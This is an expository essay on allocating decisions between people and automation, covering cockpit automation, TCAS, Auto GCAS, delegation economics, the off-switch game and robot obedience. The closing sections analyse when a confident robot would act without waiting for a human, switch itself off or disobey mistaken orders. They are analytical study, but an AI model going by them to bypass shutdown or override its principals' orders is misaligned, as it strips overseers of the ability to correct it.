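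The pilots steered most accurately when the computer handled the whole attack, and least accurately when they did it all themselves. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the weapon (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer released it (3.81 seconds). They reported no difference in workload.

The results only weakly support Hancock's conclusion that weapon release should be left to pilots. The half-second gain on the gauges came with less accurate steering. The automated runs lasted only six minutes, so they could hardly have produced the boredom that Mackworth found. The pilots also performed nearly perfectly on some measures, which could have hidden differences between the arrangements.

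One detail of the experiment better supports giving the pilots control. Hancock had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target, and afterwards asked the pilots how many targets it had destroyed correctly. All but one of their answers took the error into account. The pilots in the fully automatic runs had noticed the mistake but could not stop the weapon. If they had controlled its release, they could have acted on what they knew in time.

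### Aborting a take-off

Keeping the last step for a person is harder when there is little time to take it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, examined an engine-failure alarm during take-off. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculate for each flight from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Below V1 they should stop, and at V1 or above they should take off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, understand the situation, decide and start to close the throttles.

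Inagaki's analysis begins when the alarm sounds. The alarm may be false. The pilot may understand the situation correctly, but may also misread it or hesitate, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Finally, Inagaki compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides.

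Who should decide can change with speed, as these invented figures illustrate. One alarm in ten is false, and the computer stops the aircraft after every alarm. The pilot is better informed and can tell a false alarm from a real one, but hesitates in one case out of ten and then brakes late.

| Speed when the alarm sounds | Loss from a needless stop | Average loss from a late stop | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
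|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Just below V1 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 10 |

Inagaki's mathematical results follow the same pattern. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. If the pilot in the example hesitated in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, the pilot should decide even just below V1.

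A better display can reduce hesitation. An "engine failure" warning means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" and found that it worked better than a conventional warning. However, people's decisions were less accurate with this display than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

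Airline pilots still decide for themselves whether to abort a takeoff, but designers already influence that decision by withholding information. According to Inagaki, an aircraft may delay its fire bell until it has climbed to 400 feet or until 25 seconds after V1. By then the crew can deal with the fire without being tempted to brake when too little runway is left to stop.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

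An automatic warning can also arrive while a person is giving a different instruction. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is an onboard device that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio signals. It first warns the crew of traffic. If a collision seems likely, it gives an instruction such as "climb", which pilots should start to follow within five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

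On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The last minute went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
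| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, while the Boeing crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, 69 of them in the Tupolev.

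*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, identified two immediate causes of the accident. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS. Two organisational failures also contributed. The rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. According to the pilots' website Code7700, the controller was covering two screens while telephones and warning equipment were out of service.

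The 1951 rule would not have helped the Tupolev crew much, because they had no good way to tell whether the controller or TCAS was better informed. The controller could see traffic over a wide area, but he did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The two TCAS units had measured the conflict directly and coordinated a solution, but it depended on both crews following it. The controller's instruction might well have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

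In late 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil flying, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else. They must inform the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must then leave the manoeuvre to them until the conflict is over. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, believed only fundamentals such as avoiding the ground should come before a TCAS instruction. The rule's main advantage is that each crew can predict what the other will do, and it does not require TCAS to be better informed in every case.

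People may not follow a rule even when it is clear. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes how an Airbus airliner and a small business jet nearly collided over Switzerland in June 2011. The business jet's crew began to follow TCAS, then followed a controller's instruction instead, and the aircraft passed about 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can now fly the TCAS manoeuvre, and the pilots can still take over.

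### Automatic ground collision avoidance

TCAS can only help a crew who can respond. Hard turns in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out, and a disoriented pilot may not realise the aircraft is diving. The Air Force mainly addresses this on the F-16 with Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

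The system uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to repeatedly compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it starts a recovery "at the last instant" that can still prevent a crash. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can override the recovery from the control stick.

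The late trigger matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. One of the design requirements listed by Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, is that the system should activate only when it has to. Pilots would probably switch off a computer that kept interrupting their attacks. Waiting also gives the system better evidence about the pilot's condition, without a medical sensor. Suppose the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the danger in one steep dive out of 1,000. Ten seconds before the last safe moment, half of the alert pilots are still diving, so the chance that a pilot who is still diving is unconscious or unaware is only 0.2 per cent. At the last safe moment, only one alert pilot in 10,000 has not begun to pull up, so the chance is about 91 per cent.

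The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that within months the system had pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. In May 2016 it saved a trainee from an allied country who had blacked out in a hard turn. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the trainee to recover. The instructor knew what to do but could not control the trainee's aircraft, and the trainee could not hear the call. Thuloweit describes the trainee's later meeting with the system's testers in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

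Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped to develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The individual saves are strong evidence, because the flight data show where the aircraft was heading. The 98 per cent figure is an estimate of what the system could do, not a comparison of death rates before and after the Air Force introduced it.

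Much less has been published about the system's failures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that testers were still working on fixes for "issues found in the field", but did not say what they were. The published totals do not include unnecessary recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system depends on accurate navigation and an accurate map, and a pull-up cannot save an aircraft that is already too low or too slow. Engineers were still extending and upgrading it in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

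Auto GCAS closely follows the 1951 advice that machines should monitor people. The pilot flies, keeps practising and knows what the aircraft is doing, while the computer enforces one simple safety rule. Aerospace America reported that the engineer Amy Pritchett criticised designs in which autonomy "grabs the controls" and people merely watch. Auto GCAS partly avoids this problem because it takes the controls for only a few seconds and the pilot actively flies the rest of the time.

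### When a machine should act without asking

The engineer Thomas Sheridan helped develop a widely used scale of automation. At level 5, a computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4, where a computer only recommends an action, and automatic ground collision avoidance at level 6.

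Whether a computer should act at once or ask the pilot first depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a computer predicts a crash and is right 99 times out of 100. A crash does 1,000 units of harm and a needless pull-up does 1. If the computer acts at once, the expected harm is 0.01. If it asks first, and the pilot gives the right answer in time in 999 cases out of 1,000, the expected harm is 0.99, about a hundred times as much.

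Suppose the computer is deciding whether to fire at an approaching object, and that a needless shot would also mean a loss of 1,000 because it would destroy a friendly aircraft. Acting at once now has an expected loss of 10, while asking first still has an expected loss of 0.99. The case for letting a machine act alone is therefore strongest when a person probably cannot respond in time, the machine can measure the danger reliably, and a needless action would be mild and brief. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had very little time, but they could not undo a mistaken shot.

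Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, agrees that automation should take over when a person would have to act within a well-defined time window, ideally to "buy time" for the person to recover. But he doubts that designers can always define such windows or know how long the machine should wait. If the choice is left to the person, someone who is overloaded may have no attention to spare for calling in help. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, tired people were less likely to switch on the automation when they were supposed to use it.

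An override has to work with the actions a person will naturally take. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. A pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot tried to climb while the pilot pushed the controls forward to land. Pushing did not disconnect the autopilot, which treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and worked against it.

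The pilot must also be able to make an override last. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Pilots could counter it with a switch, but it pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. MCAS had authority to act without the pilot's approval, but it relied on poor information and could repeat its mistake after a better-informed pilot had corrected it.

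However, an override that responds to every movement of the controls would cause problems in Auto GCAS, because a disoriented pilot may confidently pull or push the wrong way and an unconscious one may slump against the stick. Requiring a separate, deliberate action makes an accidental override less likely, but the action takes longer and the pilot has to remember it. Designers have to choose between these risks for each system, depending on whether pilot confusion or computer error is more likely.

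Switching the automation off is only the start of regaining control. Sheridan points out that people need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes much more than the designers expect. The machine should therefore show clearly that it has taken control and why, and hand back an aircraft that is stable and has height to spare. A pilot who wakes up in a gentle climb rather than a dive has time to find out what happened.

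## When the informed party has different goals

An override protects people from a decider who is confused or mistaken, and it can also protect them from one who understands the situation perfectly but has different goals. Fitts and colleagues had little reason to consider the second danger, because the pilots and controllers they wrote about nearly always wanted the same thing. When goals differ, the best-informed party may be the wrong one to decide, though often only if the difference is surprisingly large.

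### A pilot who gains from landing

In the landing example, a pilot who follows a 90 per cent accurate inspection report has an expected payoff of 5.2. Suppose the pilot also receives a private gain b from every landing, perhaps because the airline pays him a bonus for punctuality or he wants to sleep at home.

After a "poor" report, the runway is still good with a probability of about 0.31, so landing is worth about −66 to everyone else. If the pilot's private gain from landing, b, is below 66, he diverts, as the others would want. A pilot with a private gain of 60, six times what a safe landing is worth to the others, makes the same choices as one with no private gain, so the others lose nothing by delegating to him. If b is above 66, he lands whatever the report says, and the expected value to the others is −12. A controller who has no report and always diverts gets them 0, so the controller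 should decide in that case.

The limit depends on the quality of the information:

| Accuracy of the report | Value of following it | Private gain above which the pilot always lands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 5.2 | 66 |
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 100 |

Better information makes it safer to delegate to a pilot who is biased toward landing, because strong evidence of danger is harder to act against. A bias against landing changes the pilot's decision at a much smaller size. Landing after a "good" report is worth only about 7 to everyone else, so a pilot whose personal aversion to landing amounts to 8, perhaps from fear of blame for an accident, always diverts. The result is no worse than having no report, but the report goes unused.

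The controller could also keep the decision and ask the pilot what was in the report. If b is below 66, the pilot has no reason to lie, and the controller can follow his answer and get the full 5.2. If b is higher, the pilot always answers "good", and the controller, knowing this, ignores him and diverts. Asking is therefore as good as delegating when the pilot is mildly biased, and better when he is strongly biased. *Accept or Reject* finds a similar equivalence in a fuller model, where an uninformed person must accept or reject a project. When the advice that person receives is informative, it leads to the same outcome as delegation. Evidence in that model varies in strength, so the number of bad projects accepted rises gradually with bias instead of all at once.

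This assumes that the controller knows the pilot's gain, b. If some pilots have a gain above 66 and the controller cannot tell which, following pilots' answers is worthwhile only while those pilots make up less than about 30 per cent of the total. Keeping the reports and checking them afterwards would help. A pilot with a gain of 80 who faces a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 150 has a net gain of only 65, and so goes back to diverting.

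### Why a biased expert gives vague advice

Many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it, and a small bias can matter more in these. Suppose the right amount of extra fuel for a flight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 tonne. The captain has studied the route and knows the right amount, x, while the airline knows only the range. Too little fuel causes diversions and too much is expensive to carry, so the airline's loss is the square of the difference between the amount loaded and x. The captain must handle any shortage and doesn't pay for the fuel, so he would like x + b, and his loss is the square of the difference between the amount loaded and x + b. With b = 0.1, he wants 100 kilograms more than the airline does.

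*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard economic model of advice, which shows what an informed party can communicate when nobody can check the message. If its goals differ from the recipient's, the informed party cannot credibly report exact figures. For example, if an airline believed whatever fuel figure it received, a captain who needed 0.4 tonnes would ask for 0.5. If the airline learned to subtract 0.1, he would ask for 0.6 to get the same amount, and so on.

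Crawford and Sobel showed that the informed party will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With b = 0.1, the captain can tell the airline only whether the truth is below or above 0.3 tonnes. The airline then loads the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65 tonnes.

With only these two messages, the captain is honest, because he wants to exaggerate by 0.1 tonnes and the only exaggeration available is much larger. If he needs 0.25 tonnes, he would like 0.35. The low message gets him 0.2 tonnes less than he would like and the high one 0.3 tonnes more, so he truthfully sends the low one. If he needs 0.35 tonnes, he would like 0.45. The high message gets him closer to that, so he sends it, which is also truthful.

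Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, so the airline learns least about flights that need a lot of fuel. A smaller bias allows finer advice, with three ranges at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, no informative advice is possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

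### Deciding, asking or delegating

The airline can choose an amount without consulting the captain, choose after hearing his report, or let him choose. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares these options in a study of financial advisers, who know more than their customers and may earn commission on what they sell. An airline that knows nothing does best to load 0.5 tonnes, for an average loss of 1/12. If the captain decides, he always loads b too much, so the loss is b². If the airline decides after hearing one of n ranges, its average loss is

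1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3.

The last column below shows a further option, in which the captain chooses but may not go above a cap of 1 − b:

| Captain's bias b | Airline decides uninformed | Airline decides on the best possible report | Captain decides | Captain decides up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
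| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the captain's bias is b = 0.1, the airline loses three times as much by taking his advice as by letting him decide. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that, in this model, delegating the decision is better than asking for advice whenever the advice can convey any information. The result also holds for other loss functions and distributions, as long as the bias is small enough.

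The airline loses so much by relying on advice because it gives up most of what the captain knows to remove a small, steady error. For small values of b, its loss from advice is about b/3. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

Delegating to the captain is better for the airline than deciding without information as long as b is below 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, the captain's goals are so different that the airline can learn nothing useful from what he reports, but it should still let him decide. This is a stronger defence of the 1951 rule than the one originally offered, but it requires the airline to commit to accepting his decision. Once the airline knows that the captain has asked for 0.5 tonnes, it would prefer to load 0.4, and if he expects that, his figures become useless again. Dessein also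 found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The captain can give exact, though inflated, figures when some listeners are gullible. Suppose half of the airline's dispatchers load whatever figure they hear, half correct for the captain's bias, and he cannot tell which is which. In Ottaviani's solution, the captain adds b/(1 − p) to every figure, where p is the share who correct for bias, so with b = 0.1 he overstates by 0.2. He doesn't exaggerate further because the gullible half would then load more fuel than he wants. The sophisticated dispatchers subtract 0.2 and load exactly the right amount. The gullible ones lose 0.04 on average, four times what they would lose if everyone were gullible.

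### Limits on what the informed party may choose

A manager can delegate a decision within limits. In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström asked which options a less informed person should allow an informed but biased one to choose from. In the fuel example with b = 0.1, the best rule lets the captain load any amount up to 0.9 tonnes. He loads the maximum only when he needs between 0.8 and 1 tonne, and 0.9 is the best single amount for that range. Below the cap, he decides as before.

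With a mild bias, the cap barely improves on full delegation, so an airline that trusts its captains can reasonably do without one. The cap matters more as the bias grows. At b = 0.3, full delegation is worse than having the airline guess, but delegation with a cap is much better than either. The limit of 0.29 therefore applies only when the airline must delegate fully or not at all, and some delegation is worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. The airline has to know the captain's bias to set the right cap.

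A cap works well when the expert always wants more than the person delegating the decision does. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions under which it is best to let the expert choose anything within a single unbroken range, and find that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Kleiner notes that economists have used such results to explain why managers face spending caps, regulators impose price ceilings and trade agreements set maximum tariffs.

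Sometimes it is better to forbid options in the middle. *Optimal Delegation* (2000) argues that restricting someone's choices can be worthwhile even when both sides have the same goal, because the restriction affects how hard that person works to become informed. Suppose a captain shares the airline's goal, but counts the effort of working out the right amount of fuel as a loss of 0.1. His expected loss from guessing 0.5 is only 0.083, so he guesses.

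If the airline forbids amounts between 0.3 and 0.7, the captain's average loss is 0.123 with his best guess but only 0.005 with the right figure, so he now does the work to find it. The airline's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.005, even though it has banned the amounts that many flights need. The captain is a little worse off, so the airline may have to pay him for the trouble.

### Formal authority, real authority and effort

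The fuel model takes the captain's knowledge as given, but people often become best informed because they expect to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory around this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A director with formal authority can overrule a subordinate at any time. But a director who knows little about a proposal and expects it to be better than nothing will approve it, which gives the subordinate real authority.

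In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can each put effort into learning about possible projects. If the superior has formal authority and is informed, she picks the project she prefers, and the subordinate's work is wasted. The more often he expects this to happen, the less effort he puts into learning about projects.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. A pilot and an airline's operations centre can each look for a better route round a storm. The pilot's favourite route is worth 10 to him and 9 to the centre, while the centre's favourite is worth 10 to the centre and 5 to the pilot. A route chosen blindly could be dangerous, so if neither side finds anything, the flight goes the long way, which is worth 0 to both. Finding the routes with probability e costs the pilot effort worth 5e². The centre learns of them independently:

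| Chance that the centre learns the routes | Pilot's chance, if the centre can overrule him | Value to the centre | Pilot's chance, if he has authority | Value to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.0 | 100% | 9.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 7.8 | 90% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.3 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 53% | 9.2 |

In the first row the centre gets the same result whether or not it keeps the right to overrule the pilot, because it can only approve what he proposes. In the third, a centre that knows much more gets a worse result, because the pilot has stopped looking half the time. This centre would do better to give up its right to overrule him. In the last row the centre knows so much that it should keep that right. Aghion and Tirole likewise expect companies to keep decisions about activities they know very well from experience.

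A pilot who can be overruled may also withhold information. Suppose he knows something that would help the centre find the routes. In the second row, he would get 5 if the centre chose, but he has an 80 per cent chance of 10 if it stays uninformed, so he keeps quiet. If he had formal authority, he would gain by telling the centre, because it could then suggest a route whenever his own search failed.

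The power to override someone does not always discourage his effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as stealing from the company. In those cases, closer checking improves behaviour. Similarly, a machine that stops a pilot from flying into the ground should not discourage him from studying the weather. Aghion and Tirole also describe an exception in which giving someone authority makes him less willing to learn, because he already knows of an option that suits him and harms his superior. They propose ruling out that option beforehand.

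In a compromise that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can reverse the decision later but loses something by doing so. If a reversal leaves the centre 3 worse off, it will accept a route that is 1 worse than its favourite but not one that is 20 worse. The pilot then knows that his work will usually count. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president or taking over a badly run company, both of which are possible but too burdensome for minor disagreements.

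### When advice is better than delegation

Dessein's result may reverse when the expert can choose what to study. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert and the decider have different but related ideal actions, and the expert chooses how much to learn about each. An expert with authority learns only about his own ideal action. An expert who has to persuade the decider knows that the decider will discount advice based only on that information, and in the cases Deimen and Szalay identify, he acquires information that is equally useful to both. Communication then does better than delegation. Authority makes the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model work harder, but it may lead Deimen and Szalay's expert to study the wrong thing. A designer therefore needs to know whether the greater risk is too little study or self-serving study.

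The bias in the fuel model is also easy to correct, because the airline can just subtract 100 kilograms. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study problems with many possible actions and many unknowns. They find an equilibrium in which the expert's advice leads the decider to choose exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. In that equilibrium, keeping the final decision does not protect the decider from the expert's bias, but no information is wasted.

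The answer to who should decide can change when several decisions are considered together instead of separately. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that a principal can gain by giving an expert control of one activity if this makes the expert's advice about another more informative. This works when the activities reinforce each other, as a new product line and a factory to make it might. When one activity can replace the other, sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best choice.

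An intermediary who passes on information may also have goals of its own. Liang models a minister who can learn what a junior official knows only through a senior official, and who cannot delegate the decision to the junior. The minister must choose between deciding on the senior official's filtered advice and letting that official decide. Deciding on the advice can be better even where Dessein's comparison would favour delegation. The senior official's influence comes from being close to the minister, since the information itself comes from the junior official.

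In all these models, each side knows its own aims, but a machine that is uncertain what people want may not know its own.

### Laboratory and field tests

People in experiments are more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. In Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang's 2006 laboratory version of Crawford and Sobel's game, senders revealed more information than predicted and receivers relied on it more. Chung and Harbaugh tested a simpler situation, in which an expert recommends one of two actions and the decider may also choose neither, like a customer who leaves a shop without buying. When deciders knew that the expert gained more from one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to choose neither. Honest experts and partial discounting both make advice more useful than it is in the fuel table, so delegation's advantage at b = 0.1 is probably less than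 threefold for real people.

Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested Aghion and Tirole's ideas in 2013. Their subjects often kept authority even when they would have earned more by delegating it, and some seem to have valued it for its own sake. Those with authority worked harder than was profitable, and many subordinates worked less than was in their own interest. The results support the theory's prediction about the direction of the effect on effort, but contradict its assumption that people give up authority when it pays.

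In a field experiment published in 2021, Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, to study 600 officials in 26 districts who bought ordinary supplies for public offices. These officials knew the local sellers, but they could waste money or favour friends, so monitors in a separate office had to approve their purchases. The researchers moved some of the monitors' authority to a randomly chosen group of buyers. The prices this group paid fell by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year.

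The Punjab result is good evidence for delegation, but for a somewhat different reason than the one in Dessein's model. The model assumes that the less informed party wants the right thing and only lacks facts, whereas some of these monitors themselves caused delays and higher prices. Paying buyers for good performance had little effect overall but worked where the monitor was prompt. Before taking authority from an informed party with doubtful goals, a designer should consider the goals of whoever would get it instead.

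Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2018) studied the value of discretion more directly, with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly better with pollution rules, and the random visits found fewer extreme offenders than the visits the regulator chose. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The finding about extreme offenders does not depend on the model.

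Hiring provides evidence against the rule. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers and let managers overrule its recommendations. The managers had met the applicants, so they could take into account things the test didn't measure. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Some may have judged badly, like the bail judges in New York, and others may have hired people they liked. An employer can limit the number of exceptions without knowing the reason for them, but it needs to know the reason before deciding whether to train the managers or change what they gain from a good hire.

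## Machines that know more facts than the people they serve

A machine whose only purpose is to serve people can still serve them badly, because nobody can write down everything that people care about. The 1951 rule gives the decision to the best-informed party, but here the machine has more of the facts and the people know more about what they want.

Suppose a computer has the exact probability, 0.8, that the runway in the landing example is good. If its designers programmed it to count landing on a poor runway as a loss of 20, it calculates that landing is worth 4 and lands the plane. But if the loss to the passengers is really 100, landing is worth −12 to them. The ten psychologists of 1951 could ignore this problem because pilots and controllers already agreed on how bad a crash would be.

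Better facts sometimes make such a mistake harmless. A computer with certain information about the runway's condition would land on a good runway and avoid a poor one, whichever figure it used. But some decisions also depend on people's preferences. Two patients with identical scans may choose differently between a longer life and a less painful one, so a computer that predicts both outcomes perfectly still needs information about which one the patient prefers.

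### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine in this position. A robot can take an action worth U to a person. The robot aims to make U as large as possible, but it has only probabilities for U, while the person knows its value. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

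Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting for that person's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting helps because the robot learns from the person's choice whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information cannot hurt a lone decider. So even a very confident robot never has a reason to disable the switch if the person is faultless. But the person's choice must depend on U. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from that and would gain nothing by leaving the switch connected.

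Real people make mistakes. If a person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off only if e is below about 0.43. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person | Waiting is best if the person's error rate is below |
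|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

The robot's behavior above the limit also changes. At 0.6 it switches itself off, which is at least safe, but at 0.9 it goes ahead without the person. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a person who makes any mistakes.

A fixed error rate may be unfair to people, who tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a formula in which the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 10, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.4 to the robot whose probability is 0.6, so it waits. Waiting is worth 6.3 to the robot whose probability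 is 0.9, but acting at once is worth 7, so it acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Sometimes a machine should not wait for the person it serves to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

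Uncertainty makes a robot willing to wait, but too much makes it less useful, because the person in the game can only stop a proposal, not make one. Suppose there are ten possible actions, one worth 10 and nine worth −20. A robot that knows nothing about the person's wishes proposes one at random, and a person who makes no mistakes stops it nine times out of ten, so the average value is 1. A robot that had worked out the right action would bring 10. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and making them more willing to wait reduced their usefulness more when they had more actions to choose from.

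### When each side lacks something

The off-switch game assumes that the person has all the important knowledge, because knowing U means knowing both the facts and one's own wishes. A person facing a better-informed machine is in a weaker position. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players do not see everything, and a small example shows why this matters.

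A computer on a small aircraft can take a shortcut through cloud. Only the computer knows whether the air there is smooth (probability 0.6) or rough, and only the passenger knows whether he would mind a rough ride (probability 0.5). The shortcut is worth −20 if the air is rough and the passenger minds, and 10 otherwise. Flying the long way is worth 0.

| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| The computer decides alone | 6 |
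| The passenger decides without knowing about the air | 5 |
| The computer reports on the air and the passenger decides | 8 |
| The computer decides in smooth air and asks the passenger in rough air | 8 |

The passenger never misjudges his own wishes, yet a computer that always asked him without explaining would do worse than one that never asked. In the last arrangement, he can infer from being asked that the air is rough, provided he knows under what conditions the computer asks. The computer decides without asking him on 60 per cent of flights, and he loses nothing by it. So the result that a machine should always wait for a faultless person no longer holds when the machine has private information.

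A cautious designer would still have a reason to prefer the arrangement with a report on every flight, because it has the same average value and lets the passenger refuse at any time if he suspects a fault. But it protects him only as far as the reports are true. If the computer always reported smooth air and the passenger believed it, the average value would fall to 4, less than he would get by deciding without a report.

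### When obedience costs value

People give machines orders as well as permission, and some of the orders are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives a robot the wrong order. The robot learns the person's preferences from a series of orders and chooses each time whether to obey. Its autonomy advantage is the expected extra value it produces compared with a robot that always obeys.

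Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs. It can do better than the obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying. When the person makes more errors, the robot has more to gain in the long run but takes longer to learn what the person wants, because the orders are poorer evidence.

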